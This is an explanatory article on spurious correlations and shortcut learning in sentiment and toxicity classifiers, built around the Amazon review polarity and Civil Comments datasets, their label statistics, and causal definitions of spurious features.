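# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in text classifiers: evidence from Amazon review sentiment and Civil Comments toxicity

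## The two datasets and what a shortcut is

Text classification assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. A shop can use it to sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and a news site can use it to pick out abusive comments for a moderator. The program, called a classifier, learns from texts already labelled with the right category and then predicts the category of new texts. It often does this well, but some words are correlated with a category in the training texts without having any bearing on it, and a classifier that relies on them makes mistakes on texts where the correlation doesn't hold.

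A classifier can label the negative review "lackluster performances" as positive because "performances" often appeared alongside praise in the training reviews. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this example. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of benchmarks for testing models on data unlike their training data, includes a news-site comment that asks "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" The comment is labeled "non-toxic", but a classifier that treats "Black" or "LGBT" as a sign of abuse would flag it.

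### Shortcuts, spurious tokens and genuine tokens

Chew and colleagues' toy training set has four reviews. Three are positive, and all three contain "performances", described as excellent, strong and exquisite, or stunning. The fourth, "The movie was horrible", is negative. Two rules classify all four reviews correctly. One looks for words of praise or blame. The other calls a review positive if it contains "performances" and negative if it doesn't. The training score therefore gives no reason to prefer the first rule, and the second is simpler because it needs only one word. But the second rule wrongly labels "lackluster performances" positive.

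A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task and may fail elsewhere. In the toy example, all three training reviews that contain "performances" are positive, but the one test review that contains it is not. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious correlation in the data. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores, so counting words in the data cannot show whether the model relies on them.

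Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *spurious token* is a word that correlates with a label but doesn't help determine it, such as "performances" here or "movie" in a set of mostly negative film reviews. A *genuine token*, such as "excellent", "horrible" or "disappointing", does help determine the label. Chew and colleagues define the difference causally. Roughly, replacing "excellent" with "horrible" in a review changes the correct label, while replacing "performances" with "costumes" does not.

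Whether a token is spurious depends on the task. "Movie" has no bearing on whether a reviewer was pleased, but it would be a good cue for a program that sorts reviews by type of product. Readers could disagree about other words, such as "refund", which expresses no opinion but which most people would count against a product.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, suggest that such links in toxicity data may come from who comments online, the biases of the people who label the comments, and how researchers choose which comments to label. Abusive comments often attack particular groups, so names such as "gay" and "Muslim" can become tied to the toxic label even though the names are neutral. A better labelling guide would do little to remove a link that comes from which groups are attacked online.

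### Standard training and fine-tuning

*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), means fitting a model to minimise its average error over all training examples. Write x_i for the i-th text, y_i for its label, f for the model and n for the number of examples. Training adjusts f to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

The loss ℓ is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives that label a low one. The formula weights every example equally and does not depend on which words produced the prediction, so a correct answer based on "performances" lowers the average as much as one based on "excellent". If a link between a word and a label fails in only 2 of 100 training texts, a model that always follows it still gets 98 right.

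Most of the classifiers at issue start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already processed a very large amount of ordinary text and learned a good deal about which words are similar. In the toy example, "lackluster" does not occur in any of the four training reviews. A model trained only on those reviews would recognise only "performances" and could not tell that "lackluster" is unfavourable. A pretrained model may already have learned this from other text.

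*Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained language model further on a labelled task. The language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, the classification head, turns those numbers into a probability for each label. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts both parts at once to reduce the average loss. Chew and colleagues work mainly with RoBERTa, a widely used language model, and Koh and colleagues use DistilBERT, a smaller related model.

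Chew and colleagues argue that a pretrained model must be less prone to spurious correlations than the same model after fine-tuning, because it has seen no task labels. This seems right for "movie" but less obviously so for a word like "gay", which the model may already have seen in hostile contexts in ordinary web text.

### How Amazon binary came about

The Amazon dataset comes from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015), which set out to show that a neural network could classify text letter by letter, without being given words as units. Such networks need a lot of data, and most open datasets for text classification were small at the time, so Zhang and colleagues built eight large ones. They made two of these from a collection of Amazon reviews from the Stanford Network Analysis Project (SNAP). The collection holds 34,686,770 reviews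 by 6,643,669 users of 2,441,053 products, written over 18 years. Each review comes with the customer's rating of one to five stars, so nobody had to pay for labels.

Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Text Understanding from Scratch*, the technical report that preceded the paper, set out the steps:

- They kept reviews of between 100 and 1,014 characters. The originals ran from 3 characters to 32,788, with a mean of about 764.
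- They removed duplicates, meaning reviews with the same title and the same text.
- They made one and two stars negative and four and five stars positive.
- They dropped three-star reviews, because some of those texts are not obviously positive or negative.
- They drew two million reviews for each label, and set aside 200,000 of each for testing.

The resulting dataset has 3.6 million training reviews and 400,000 test reviews, split evenly between positive and negative even though the source leans heavily towards five stars. Zhang and LeCun expected cleaner labels from leaving out three-star reviews, and pointed to earlier studies in which people agreed on the polarity of a text only about 60 to 80 percent of the time. Leaving them out also makes the task easier than it would be in a shop, which has to handle three-star reviews too. The length limits have a similar effect at the extremes,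 excluding reviews as short as "lackluster performances".

The published paper can mislead a reader about how star ratings were turned into labels for the Amazon set. In it, Zhang and colleagues write only that they proceeded as they had with the Yelp reviews, where they label three and four stars as positive. The earlier report counts the Amazon reviews at each star rating and shows that the set contains no three-star reviews.

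The results of Zhang and colleagues also suggest how well a model can do this task using single words alone. Their simplest model counts how often each of the 50,000 most frequent words occurs in a review and ignores word order, yet it gets only 9.6 percent of the test reviews wrong. Their best letter-level network gets 4.93 percent wrong. The task is much harder with all five star ratings as labels, and even the best model in the comparison gets about 40 percent of reviews wrong.

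### How Civil Comments came about

Civil Comments was a commenting system for news sites that asked readers to judge other people's comments before their own could appear. According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, the system asked two questions about each comment so that readers would separate their opinion of its content from their view of its tone. It then asked readers whether their own comment was civil. Willamette Week explained in *We're Changing our Commenting System* (2016) that it was dropping the system after six months because readers commented less and the conversation was not much more courteous.

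The platform closed in December 2017, according to *Civil Comments*, a guide page from Coral, another maker of commenting software. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) report in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* that the company made its comments public to support research on civility online. The toxicity labels are separate from the readers' judgements on the platform. They come from crowd workers, who are paid to do small rating jobs online, and from a project at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on tools against online abuse.

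Borkan and colleagues define a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. Each rater chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Duchêne and colleagues report that ten raters saw each comment, and more than a hundred saw some of them. The *toxicity score* is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic. Researchers turn this score into a yes/no label with a threshold of 0.5. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, its score is 0.6 and it is labeled toxic. If only four do, it gets the same non-toxic label as a comment that no rater called toxic.

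Crowd workers also marked about 450,000 of the comments for *identity mentions*, or references to a demographic group. They chose from lists to answer questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", with similar questions on sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Borkan and colleagues used human raters rather than a word search because raters can recognise phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which contain none of the usual group names. To make sure that raters would see identity content often, they used models from earlier rounds of labelling to preselect some of the comments. The subset is therefore not a purely random sample, and is a poor guide to how often people mention these groups online.

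An identity mention tells us what a comment is about, but not who wrote it. A comment that mentions Muslims may come from a Muslim, from someone hostile to Muslims or from someone discussing a zoning dispute. Koh and colleagues state this limit explicitly. They ask whether a classifier is fair to comments about a group, and the dataset cannot show whether it is fair to comments by members of that group.

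Koh and colleagues also made CivilComments-WILDS, the version that most work on accuracy by group now uses. They kept the comments with identity annotations and left out about 1.5 million that had only a toxicity label. They then split the news articles at random into three sets and put each comment in the same set as its article, so no comment thread appears in both training and test. This gave 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 133,782 for testing. Because some identities were rare, they merged the original list into eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Each has at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments in the test set.

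### Which dataset is which

The dataset names can be confusing. Chew and colleagues use "Amazon binary" for what the original paper calls "Amazon Review Polarity". *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) shortens that to "Ama.p" and uses "Ama.f" for the version with all five star ratings. "Jigsaw" is more confusing, because the company ran two contests on different text. The 2018 contest used comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles, and the 2019 contest used Civil Comments. Koh and colleagues drew Amazon-WILDS from a later corpus by Ni and colleagues (2019), not from the Stanford collection.

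| Name | Source of the text | Size | Label | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (SNAP) Amazon collection | Amazon reviews over 18 years | 34.7 million reviews | One to five stars | Raw material for other datasets |
| Amazon binary (Amazon Review Polarity, Ama.p) | Stanford collection | 3.6 million training, 400,000 test | Positive or negative | Experiments on word cues in sentiment |
| Amazon Review Full (Ama.f) | Stanford collection | 3 million training, 650,000 test | One to five stars | Comparison of classifiers |
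| Amazon-WILDS | Later Amazon corpus (Ni and colleagues) | 539,502 reviews | One to five stars | Tests on reviewers absent from training |
| Jigsaw 2018 | Wikipedia talk pages | – | Toxicity | Jigsaw's first contest |
| Civil Comments (Jigsaw 2019) | Comments on news sites | About 2 million, of which about 450,000 with identity annotations | Toxicity score, usually cut at 0.5 | Jigsaw's second contest, studies of identity bias |
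| CivilComments-WILDS | The identity-annotated part of Civil Comments | 448,000 comments | Toxic or non-toxic | Accuracy by group |

Published figures for two of these sizes conflict. Borkan and colleagues count 1,804,875 comments in Civil Comments, while Duchêne and colleagues count 1,999,516. The larger figure probably includes test comments from the 2019 contest. For Amazon-WILDS, Koh and colleagues give 5,008 training reviewers in the body of their paper and 1,252 in the appendix, where they also require at least 75 training reviews from each reviewer. The appendix figure must be right, because 5,008 reviewers would need at least 375,600 reviews and the training set has only 245,502.

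Two studies that name the same dataset may have trained on different data. Chew and colleagues sample 50,000 training and 50,000 test reviews from Amazon binary to save computing time. They take the same numbers from Civil Comments, after discarding enough non-toxic comments to make the two labels equally common. Duchêne and colleagues keep one in ten of the comments that fall under no toxicity category, which leaves 310,000 for training, and they test on data they have not rebalanced. Choices like these may explain a difference of a few points between two papers on "Jigsaw".

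### Why researchers use these two tasks

The most practical reason to use the Amazon polarity set is its size. Someone who wants a training set in which "movie" occurs only in negative reviews can delete every positive review that contains the word and still have plenty of the 3.6 million reviews left. The vocabulary is also manageable. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* reports that 30,000 words cover about 98 percent of the text.

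Each task also has only two labels, so it is easy to count errors and see their direction. For example, the classifier might label a positive review negative or a harmless comment toxic.

These two datasets suit work on shortcuts mainly because an ordinary reader can look at a list of the words that influence a model and spot the ones that should not matter. In a review, for example, "horrible" is relevant to the sentiment and "book" is not. Another dataset in the benchmark by Koh and colleagues consists of images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to find tumours, and the likely nuisance is that each hospital stains its slides differently. Here, by contrast, a layperson could not tell whether a model had picked up on a tumour or a stain.

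The labels in the two tasks come from different sources and can be wrong for different reasons. On Amazon, the reviewer supplies the label, which records how satisfied they were, but the text may express that satisfaction badly. In one of the sample reviews in Koh and colleagues, a customer complains that the colour of some shoes fades very quickly and that they look less black than in the picture, but gives five stars. On Civil Comments, the label comes from strangers who read the text and reacted to it.

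Of the two datasets, only Civil Comments has group annotations, which let a researcher measure any trained classifier's accuracy on each group without further work. A *group* in this literature is the set of test examples that share a label and an attribute, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. CivilComments-WILDS has sixteen groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. The groups overlap, since one comment can mention both women and Christians, and many comments belong to none of them.

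The Amazon datasets have no equivalent annotations. Amazon-WILDS records the reviewer, product and product category, so researchers can compare accuracy across reviewers, and anyone can search the reviews for "movie". But there is no agreed list of attributes that a sentiment classifier should ignore, so each research team has to decide which words to suspect or find an automatic way to look for them. Researchers using Civil Comments avoid that decision only for the annotated identities. If a toxicity classifier relied on a politician's name or the topic of taxes, its accuracy on the sixteen groups could still be high.

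## Counts of the data: class balance, identity mentions and what accuracy hides

About 8 percent of the comments in Civil Comments are toxic. Borkan and colleagues report 8.00 percent, and Duchêne and colleagues report 7.99 percent from a larger count. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses the same threshold, 0.5, and also reports 8 percent.

The part with identity annotations has a higher toxic share. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a study of how fine-tuned models perform on small groups, gives counts for each kind of comment in CivilComments-WILDS. Across the training, validation and test sets, 50,794 of the 448,000 comments are toxic, or 11.3 percent. The paper reports a ratio of 7.85 non-toxic comments to each toxic one, but its training counts give 7.82. The difference probably comes from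 rounding the two shares before dividing.

### The score for never saying "toxic"

A classifier that labels every comment non-toxic would be 92.0 percent accurate on all of Civil Comments and 88.6 percent accurate on the CivilComments-WILDS test set, where 118,558 of the 133,782 comments are non-toxic. This classifier, called the majority-class baseline, is useless to a moderator because it misses every toxic comment.

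Some trained models are less accurate than labeling every comment harmless. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, trained a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence, on 360,976 Civil Comments. It found about 5 percent of the toxic comments, and only about 15 percent of the comments it flagged were toxic. In 1,000 comments, of which 80 are toxic, it would catch 4, miss 76 and flag about 23 harmless ones. Those mistakes would leave its accuracy at about 90 percent, compared with 92 percent for labeling every comment harmless.

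On Amazon binary, 90 percent accuracy is a good score because always predicting the same class gets only 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues' word-counting model misclassified 9.6 percent of reviews, so it had learned a lot about sentiment.

Accuracy can also be high when a model fails completely on one kind of comment. In the CivilComments-WILDS test set, 8,769 comments (6.6 percent) are toxic and mention at least one of the eight identities. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score 93.4 percent, well above the baseline. Many studies therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

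Two other common measures are recall, the share of toxic comments that a model flags, and precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The naive Bayes model does badly on both. But precision also depends on how common toxic comments are in the test set. A model that flags 90 percent of toxic comments and 10 percent of non-toxic ones has a precision of 90 percent on a test set with equal numbers of each. On Civil Comments as a whole, its precision is 44 percent, because there are many more non-toxic comments to flag by mistake. Duchêne and colleagues found a similar pattern with RoBERTa, which they trained on rebalanced data and tested on the original mix. Pooled over six kinds of toxicity label, its recall was 0.89 and its precision 0.38.

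Borkan and colleagues prefer measures based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Class proportions do not affect AUC, and a classifier that gives every comment the same score gets 0.5.

### Toxicity rates by identity

Comments that mention some identities are toxic much more often than others. Borkan and colleagues publish rates for five identities, and Duchêne and colleagues give rates for the same five that are within a quarter of a percentage point. *Striving for data-model efficiency* (Rolf, Packer and colleagues, 2022) adds figures for comments about Christians and Muslims. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) covers nine identities.

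| Identity mentioned | Percent toxic, Borkan and colleagues | Percent toxic, Rolf and colleagues | Percent toxic, Vaidya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 15.0 | 15 | 9.6 |
| Female | 13.7 | 14 | 9.1 |
| Transgender | 21.3 | – | – |
| Heterosexual | 22.8 | – | – |
| Homosexual | 28.4 | – | 19.0 |
| Christian | – | 11 | 5.6 |
| Muslim | – | 24 | 14.9 |
| Jewish | – | – | 10.3 |
| Black | – | – | 19.7 |
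| White | – | – | 17.8 |
| Psychiatric or mental illness | – | – | 14.1 |

Rates in the last column should only be compared with each other. They are at least a third lower than those in the other two columns wherever the columns overlap, although Vaidya and colleagues state the same toxicity threshold of 0.5. The cause is unclear. Their rate of 14.4 percent for all nine identities together also looks high, since the size-weighted average of the separate rows is 11.5 percent. The order of the groups is more consistent across the columns where they overlap, with the lowest rate for comments about Christians, followed by comments about men and women, and much higher rates for comments about Muslims and gay people.

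Comments that mention heterosexual or white people also have high toxicity rates, probably because people who argue about sexuality or race mention both majority and minority groups. The word "white", for example, appears in the same angry threads as "Black". The rates therefore depend on which subjects people fight about as well as which groups they attack.

### A worked example

Reichert and colleagues divide the 405,130 comments with identity annotations in their copy of the data by toxicity and by whether they mention any identity:

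| | Toxic | Non-toxic | Percent toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an identity | 33,833 | 192,401 | 15.0 |
| Mentions none | 12,202 | 166,694 | 6.8 |

The odds of toxicity are the number of toxic comments divided by the number of non-toxic ones. They are 33,833 / 192,401, or 0.176, for comments that mention an identity, and 12,202 / 166,694, or 0.073, for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 2.40, where 1 would mean no link between identity mentions and toxicity.

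The result depends slightly on what counts as a mention. Reichert and colleagues count a comment if at least one rater saw an identity in it, which includes 56 percent of the comments. CivilComments-WILDS requires a majority of raters and uses only eight identities, so about 40 percent of its training comments count. LaBonte and colleagues' training counts show that 16.4 percent of these WILDS comments with identity mentions are toxic, compared with 7.9 percent of the others, an odds ratio of 2.29.

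Even with this link, a mention is a poor basis for calling a comment toxic. Flagging every comment that mentions an identity would classify about 49 percent of the table's comments correctly, while flagging none would classify about 89 percent correctly. A mention still helps a model that outputs probabilities, because 15 percent is a better estimate of the chance of toxicity than 7 percent for comments in the first row.

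The picture changes if researchers discard non-toxic comments at random until the two labels are equally common, as Chew and colleagues did before training. The odds ratio stays at 2.4, because the non-toxic counts in both rows shrink by the same factor. But now 58 percent of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 36 percent of the others. Flagging every mention is right 60 percent of the time, which beats guessing. So a balanced dataset removes the reward for never saying "toxic" while making identity a more useful cue for a yes/no answer. (Some researchers balance the identity groups as well, as a remedy.)

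Part of the link between identity mentions and toxicity comes from abuse aimed at the groups themselves, but a good deal of it has other sources. Raters also marked comments as identity attacks, and Duchêne and colleagues count only 14,761 of these in all of Civil Comments. CivilComments-WILDS alone has 29,497 toxic comments that mention one of its eight identities, so at most about half of those can carry the identity-attack label. In the others, most raters did not see an attack on identity, and the comment may be toxic because it insults a politician or another reader.

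### Why the annotated comments are not a random sample

Reichert and colleagues describe the comments with identity annotations as randomly selected. But Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of them.

The annotated comments are also not a random sample of the full dataset. If 8 percent of all comments are toxic, a random draw of 405,130 would almost certainly have a toxic share within about a tenth of a point of that, but the actual share is 11.4 percent. By subtraction, about 7.0 percent of the other 1.4 million or so comments are toxic, which is close to the 6.8 percent among annotated comments that mention no identity. The simplest explanation for the higher toxic share among annotated comments is that far more of them mention an identity.

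If the rates of 15.0 and 6.8 percent held throughout Civil Comments, an overall rate of 8 percent would mean that roughly one comment in seven mentions an identity, compared with more than half in the annotated part. This estimate could be far off, because the preselection models may have selected comments that name a group outright more often than those that only allude to one.

The 11 percent toxic share and the 89 percent baseline describe the annotated set, and a news site should not expect the same figures in its own comments. The odds ratio is safer to generalize. It would be the same in a random sample if selection for annotation depended only on whether a comment mentions an identity, though not if the models tended to select the more heated comments about each group.

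Problems also arise when researchers use the full dataset for tests by identity. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* draws 200,000 comments from the full 1.8 million and sets aside 20,000 for testing. It classes 18,217 of the test comments as mentioning no identity. But raters checked only about 22 percent of the full dataset for identity, so a sample of 20,000 should include about 15,500 unchecked comments, some of which probably mention a group. The identity groups in the test set are also small, with only 83 comments about Jewish people. If one in ten of those is toxic, a single extra mistake changes accuracy on the toxic ones by more than ten points.

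### The even split in Amazon binary

Amazon customers mostly give high ratings. Zhang and LeCun counted the reviews at each rating in the Stanford collection before they drew their samples:

| Stars | Reviews | Share | Label in Amazon binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,746,559 | 7.9% | Negative |
| 2 | 1,791,219 | 5.2% | Negative |
| 3 | 2,892,566 | 8.3% | Left out |
| 4 | 6,551,166 | 18.9% | Positive |
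| 5 | 20,705,260 | 59.7% | Positive |

Without the three-star reviews, the collection has six positive reviews for every negative one, so a program that always answered "positive" would be right 86 percent of the time. Zhang and LeCun drew equal numbers of each, keeping about one in fourteen of the positive reviews and almost half of the negative ones.

This sampling can reverse the direction of a cue. Suppose, for illustration, that film reviews make up 10 percent of negative reviews and 5 percent of positive ones. The original collection has 600 positive reviews for every 100 negative ones, so it has 30 positive film reviews for every 10 negative ones, and three-quarters of film reviews are positive. The balanced set has only 5 positive film reviews for every 10 negative ones, so two-thirds are negative. A classifier trained on the balanced set could learn to treat "movie" as a sign of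 a negative review, even though most film reviews in the original collection are positive.

Zhang and LeCun balanced only the labels, so positive and negative reviews still differ in other ways, including product category, as in the film example, and who wrote them. Customers in the collection wrote about five reviews each on average. If a customer gives everything five stars and always signs off with the same phrase, that phrase becomes a positive cue, and it will also work on the test set if that customer's reviews fall in both the training and test sets. Length could also differ between the labels, for instance if unhappy customers write more, and the dataset's length limits would only partly remove the difference.

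Except for length, these properties are hard to measure on Amazon binary itself. The released files contain each review's label, title and text, but not its reviewer or product category. Counting "movie" under each label is only a rough substitute for a product category, since some film reviews never use the word and some television reviews do. Without group annotations, nobody can make a table like the one for identity mentions. The reviewer and category records in Amazon-WILDS can't supply them, because they belong to a different set of reviews.

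### From counts to trained models

A higher toxicity rate for a group does not always mean that classifiers make more mistakes on comments about it. In the table by Vaidya and colleagues, 17.8 percent of comments that mention white people are toxic, compared with 10.3 percent of comments that mention Jewish people. Yet their list of the identities with the highest false alarm rates includes gay or lesbian, Muslim, Jewish and Black people, but not white people. Duchêne and colleagues used different models and a different measure, and their models performed worst on comments about Black, gay, Muslim and white people.

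Rolf and colleagues show that the effect of adding data also depends on model size. They fine-tuned small versions of the language model BERT on all their training comments about one group, then added comments from the rest of the data. For some groups, the extra comments made the model worse at ranking toxic comments above non-toxic ones, and how much worse varied with the number of layers in the model, even with the same data.

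An odds ratio of 2.4 means that a model could lower its training error a little by using identity mentions as a cue. A model that recognises insults well would gain less from this cue than one that doesn't, so researchers can't tell from the counts whether a model relies on it. They have to test the model itself, for example by changing the identity in a comment and checking whether the prediction changes.

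## Theory: when a word is a spurious cue and why training uses it

"Horrible" and "movie" could both occur mostly in negative reviews, with the same odds ratio, but most people would want a sentiment classifier to use "horrible" and ignore "movie". We therefore can't tell from counts alone which correlations are spurious. Researchers have proposed definitions that could settle this, but they disagree even about whether a word like "amazing" is a spurious cue.

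### Should any single word predict the label?

The strictest definition comes from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). A *competency problem* is a task in which no single feature of the input carries information about the label. With two labels and words as the features, this means that

p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every word x_i

"Amazing" appears in praise, but also in "not amazing" and "amazing that anyone finished it". A fluent reader judges the whole sentence, so Gardner and colleagues count a link between either "amazing" or "performances" and positive reviews as spurious. They accept that "amazing" helps someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately, but they are concerned with tests of language understanding, which a model could pass by learning which words go with which label.

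To find words that break the rule, they compute a z-statistic. Write n for the number of times a word occurs, p̂ for the share of those occurrences that come with a given label, and p0 for the share expected if there were no link:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

Suppose a word occurs 400 times in a balanced set of reviews, and 240 of those occurrences are in positive reviews. Then p̂ is 0.6, p0 is 0.5 and the denominator is √(0.25 / 400) = 0.025, so z = 0.1 / 0.025 = 4. A word with the same 60 percent share but only 40 occurrences has a z of about 1.3, which chance could easily produce.

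Whether a z of 4 is high enough depends on how many words one tests. A particular word has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching 4 or more by chance, so in a vocabulary of 28,000 words, about one will do so on average. Gardner and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With their error rate of 0.01 and 28,000 words, the cut-off is about 5, so the word in the example does not reach it.

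On a dataset as large as Amazon binary, almost any common word could pass the z test. A word that occurs a million times reaches a z of 5 when only 50.25 percent of its occurrences are in positive reviews. The statistic measures how sure we can be that a link exists, not how strong it is. In Reichert and colleagues' table of Civil Comments, identity mentions have a z of about 54 but an odds ratio of only 2.4, with p0 set to the overall toxic share of 11.4 percent.

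Gardner and colleagues model the source of such imbalances as a person who builds a dataset and sometimes rejects an example because a word seems to clash with its label. If the person rejects a fraction r of the negative examples that contain "amazing", the positive share of the remaining examples with that word is 1 / (2 − r). Rejecting one in three gives a share of 60 percent. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 60 percent and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

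They also checked whether models pick up these links, using a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. They gave a fine-tuned model single words as input. For each label, the average probability the model assigned to that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z-statistics than for the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are very unlike real sentences, as they point out, so a model may treat the same words differently in context.

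### Eisenstein's reply

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike in "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both words may correlate with positive reviews. But it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, and hard to imagine reviewers who ordinarily use "amazing" to mean "bad". Chew and colleagues' swapping test also distinguishes the two words, since only "amazing" affects the correct label.

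He uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect the label without correlating with it. In one case, reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi. If 80 percent of pizza reviews are positive, "pizza" predicts the label well, yet swapping it for "sushi" never changes the correct label.

The reverse case needs four sentences:

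- "The pizza was delicious" (positive)
- "The pizza wasn't disappointing" (positive)
- "The pizza was disappointing" (negative)
- "The pizza wasn't delicious" (negative)

If all four are equally common, every word occurs equally often with each label, so all the z-statistics are zero and the data meet Gardner and colleagues' condition. But changing "was" to "wasn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", always flips the correct label.

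Eisenstein concludes that an uneven split between labels is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. Someone who knows the task has to decide which of the unevenly split words shouldn't matter. This seems the better approach for a shop or a comment moderator, since the stricter definition would also count "horrible" as spurious. The z-statistic is still a reasonable way to list words for a person to inspect.

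### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the swapping test into a requirement on the classifier. Let Z be an attribute that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

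f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food", for instance, should not change the predicted sentiment. Nobody can fully check this requirement, because each review exists in only one version and a different genre might have changed many of its words. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a consequence of invariance that is measurable in ordinary data, and add a penalty to the training loss when a model violates it.

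A *marginal* penalty compares the model's outputs on all texts with the attribute to its outputs on all texts without it. A *conditional* penalty makes the same comparison separately within each label. Which penalty is right depends on whether the label affects the text or the text affects the label.

Veitch and colleagues treat the star rating as the cause of the review text, because a customer writes the review to explain the score. Suppose 80 percent of book reviews are positive but only 50 percent of clothing reviews are. A perfect classifier that ignores product type will label a larger share of book reviews positive. The marginal penalty would penalize this difference, but the conditional penalty would not, because among positive reviews the classifier treats books and clothing alike.

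The direction reverses if the task is to predict whether readers will vote a review helpful, because the readers respond to the text. Suppose that sentiment is now the attribute to ignore, and that people who buy books both write more positive reviews and vote more generously. A positive review then needs less useful content to earn the same votes. Among reviews voted helpful, the positive ones will on average be less useful, and a classifier that judges only the useful content should score them lower. Here the conditional penalty would count a correct difference as a fault, and the marginal penalty is the right one. (If the link comes only from how researchers selected the data, the conditional penalty can be right in this direction too.)

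Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, from the later corpus that Amazon-WILDS also uses. In one experiment they attached one of two meaningless endings to very common words such as "the", and sampled the reviews so that one ending appeared in 70 percent of the positive reviews. They then swapped the endings in the test reviews. The predicted label changed in as few as 1.4 percent of reviews with the conditional penalty, which matches the causal direction for star ratings, and in as few as 2.8 percent with the marginal penalty.

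Two further experiments used real features of the reviews, with sentiment as the attribute to ignore. One model predicted helpfulness votes, and another predicted whether the product carried the category tag "Clothing". The researchers arranged the training data so that only 30 percent of positive reviews had the target label, then varied that figure in the test data. The ordinary helpfulness classifier's accuracy fell below chance when the figure rose to 80 percent. Models with the matching penalty were more accurate under this shift but somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. On the category task, the marginal penalty made the model *more* sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

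These experiments support the claim about direction, but they aren't evidence that ordinary sentiment classifiers rely on product words, because sentiment was the nuisance in both of the more natural tests. The penalties also require each training text to be labeled with the attribute, and Amazon binary has no labels for product category.

Civil Comments records identity mentions, and its toxicity labels come from raters who read the text. Those two facts would suggest using the marginal penalty, which pushes a classifier toward the same distribution of toxicity scores whether or not a comment mentions gay people. But Veitch and colleagues assume that the parts of the text unaffected by the attribute are also statistically independent of it, and they warn that their method discards too much information when a common cause links the two. Hostility may be such a cause, since a hostile writer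 may choose both the group and the insult. This may partly explain why comments that mention gay people are toxic far more often than average.

### Words that matter only in context

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers have used "spurious" for two kinds of word. The first kind, such as "Titanic", does not affect a review's sentiment, but may correlate with positive reviews because famous films get good reviews. The second kind, such as "not", may correlate with negative reviews and does affect sentiment, but only in combination with other words.

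Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to separate words like "Titanic" from words like "not". The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing a word with another that fits the sentence changes the correct label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label changes that label to the one in question. "Titanic" scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity, because removing it from "not good" reverses the meaning, but low on sufficiency. A phrase like "the movie is brilliant" scores high on sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that a strict reading of this definition makes nearly every feature spurious, because context can modify almost any of them.

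*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022), a talk by their co-author He He, gives a toy example of how removing correlations without regard to this difference can go wrong. The training data start with "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative), so a simple word-counting model gives "book" a positive weight and "movie" a negative one. Adding "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive) brings both weights to zero. But it also brings the weight of "good" to zero, because "good" now occurs once with each label.

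The difference also affects which test to use. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make a minimal change that should flip it. An invariance test suits "Titanic", but "not" needs a sensitivity test because adding or removing it should change the prediction.

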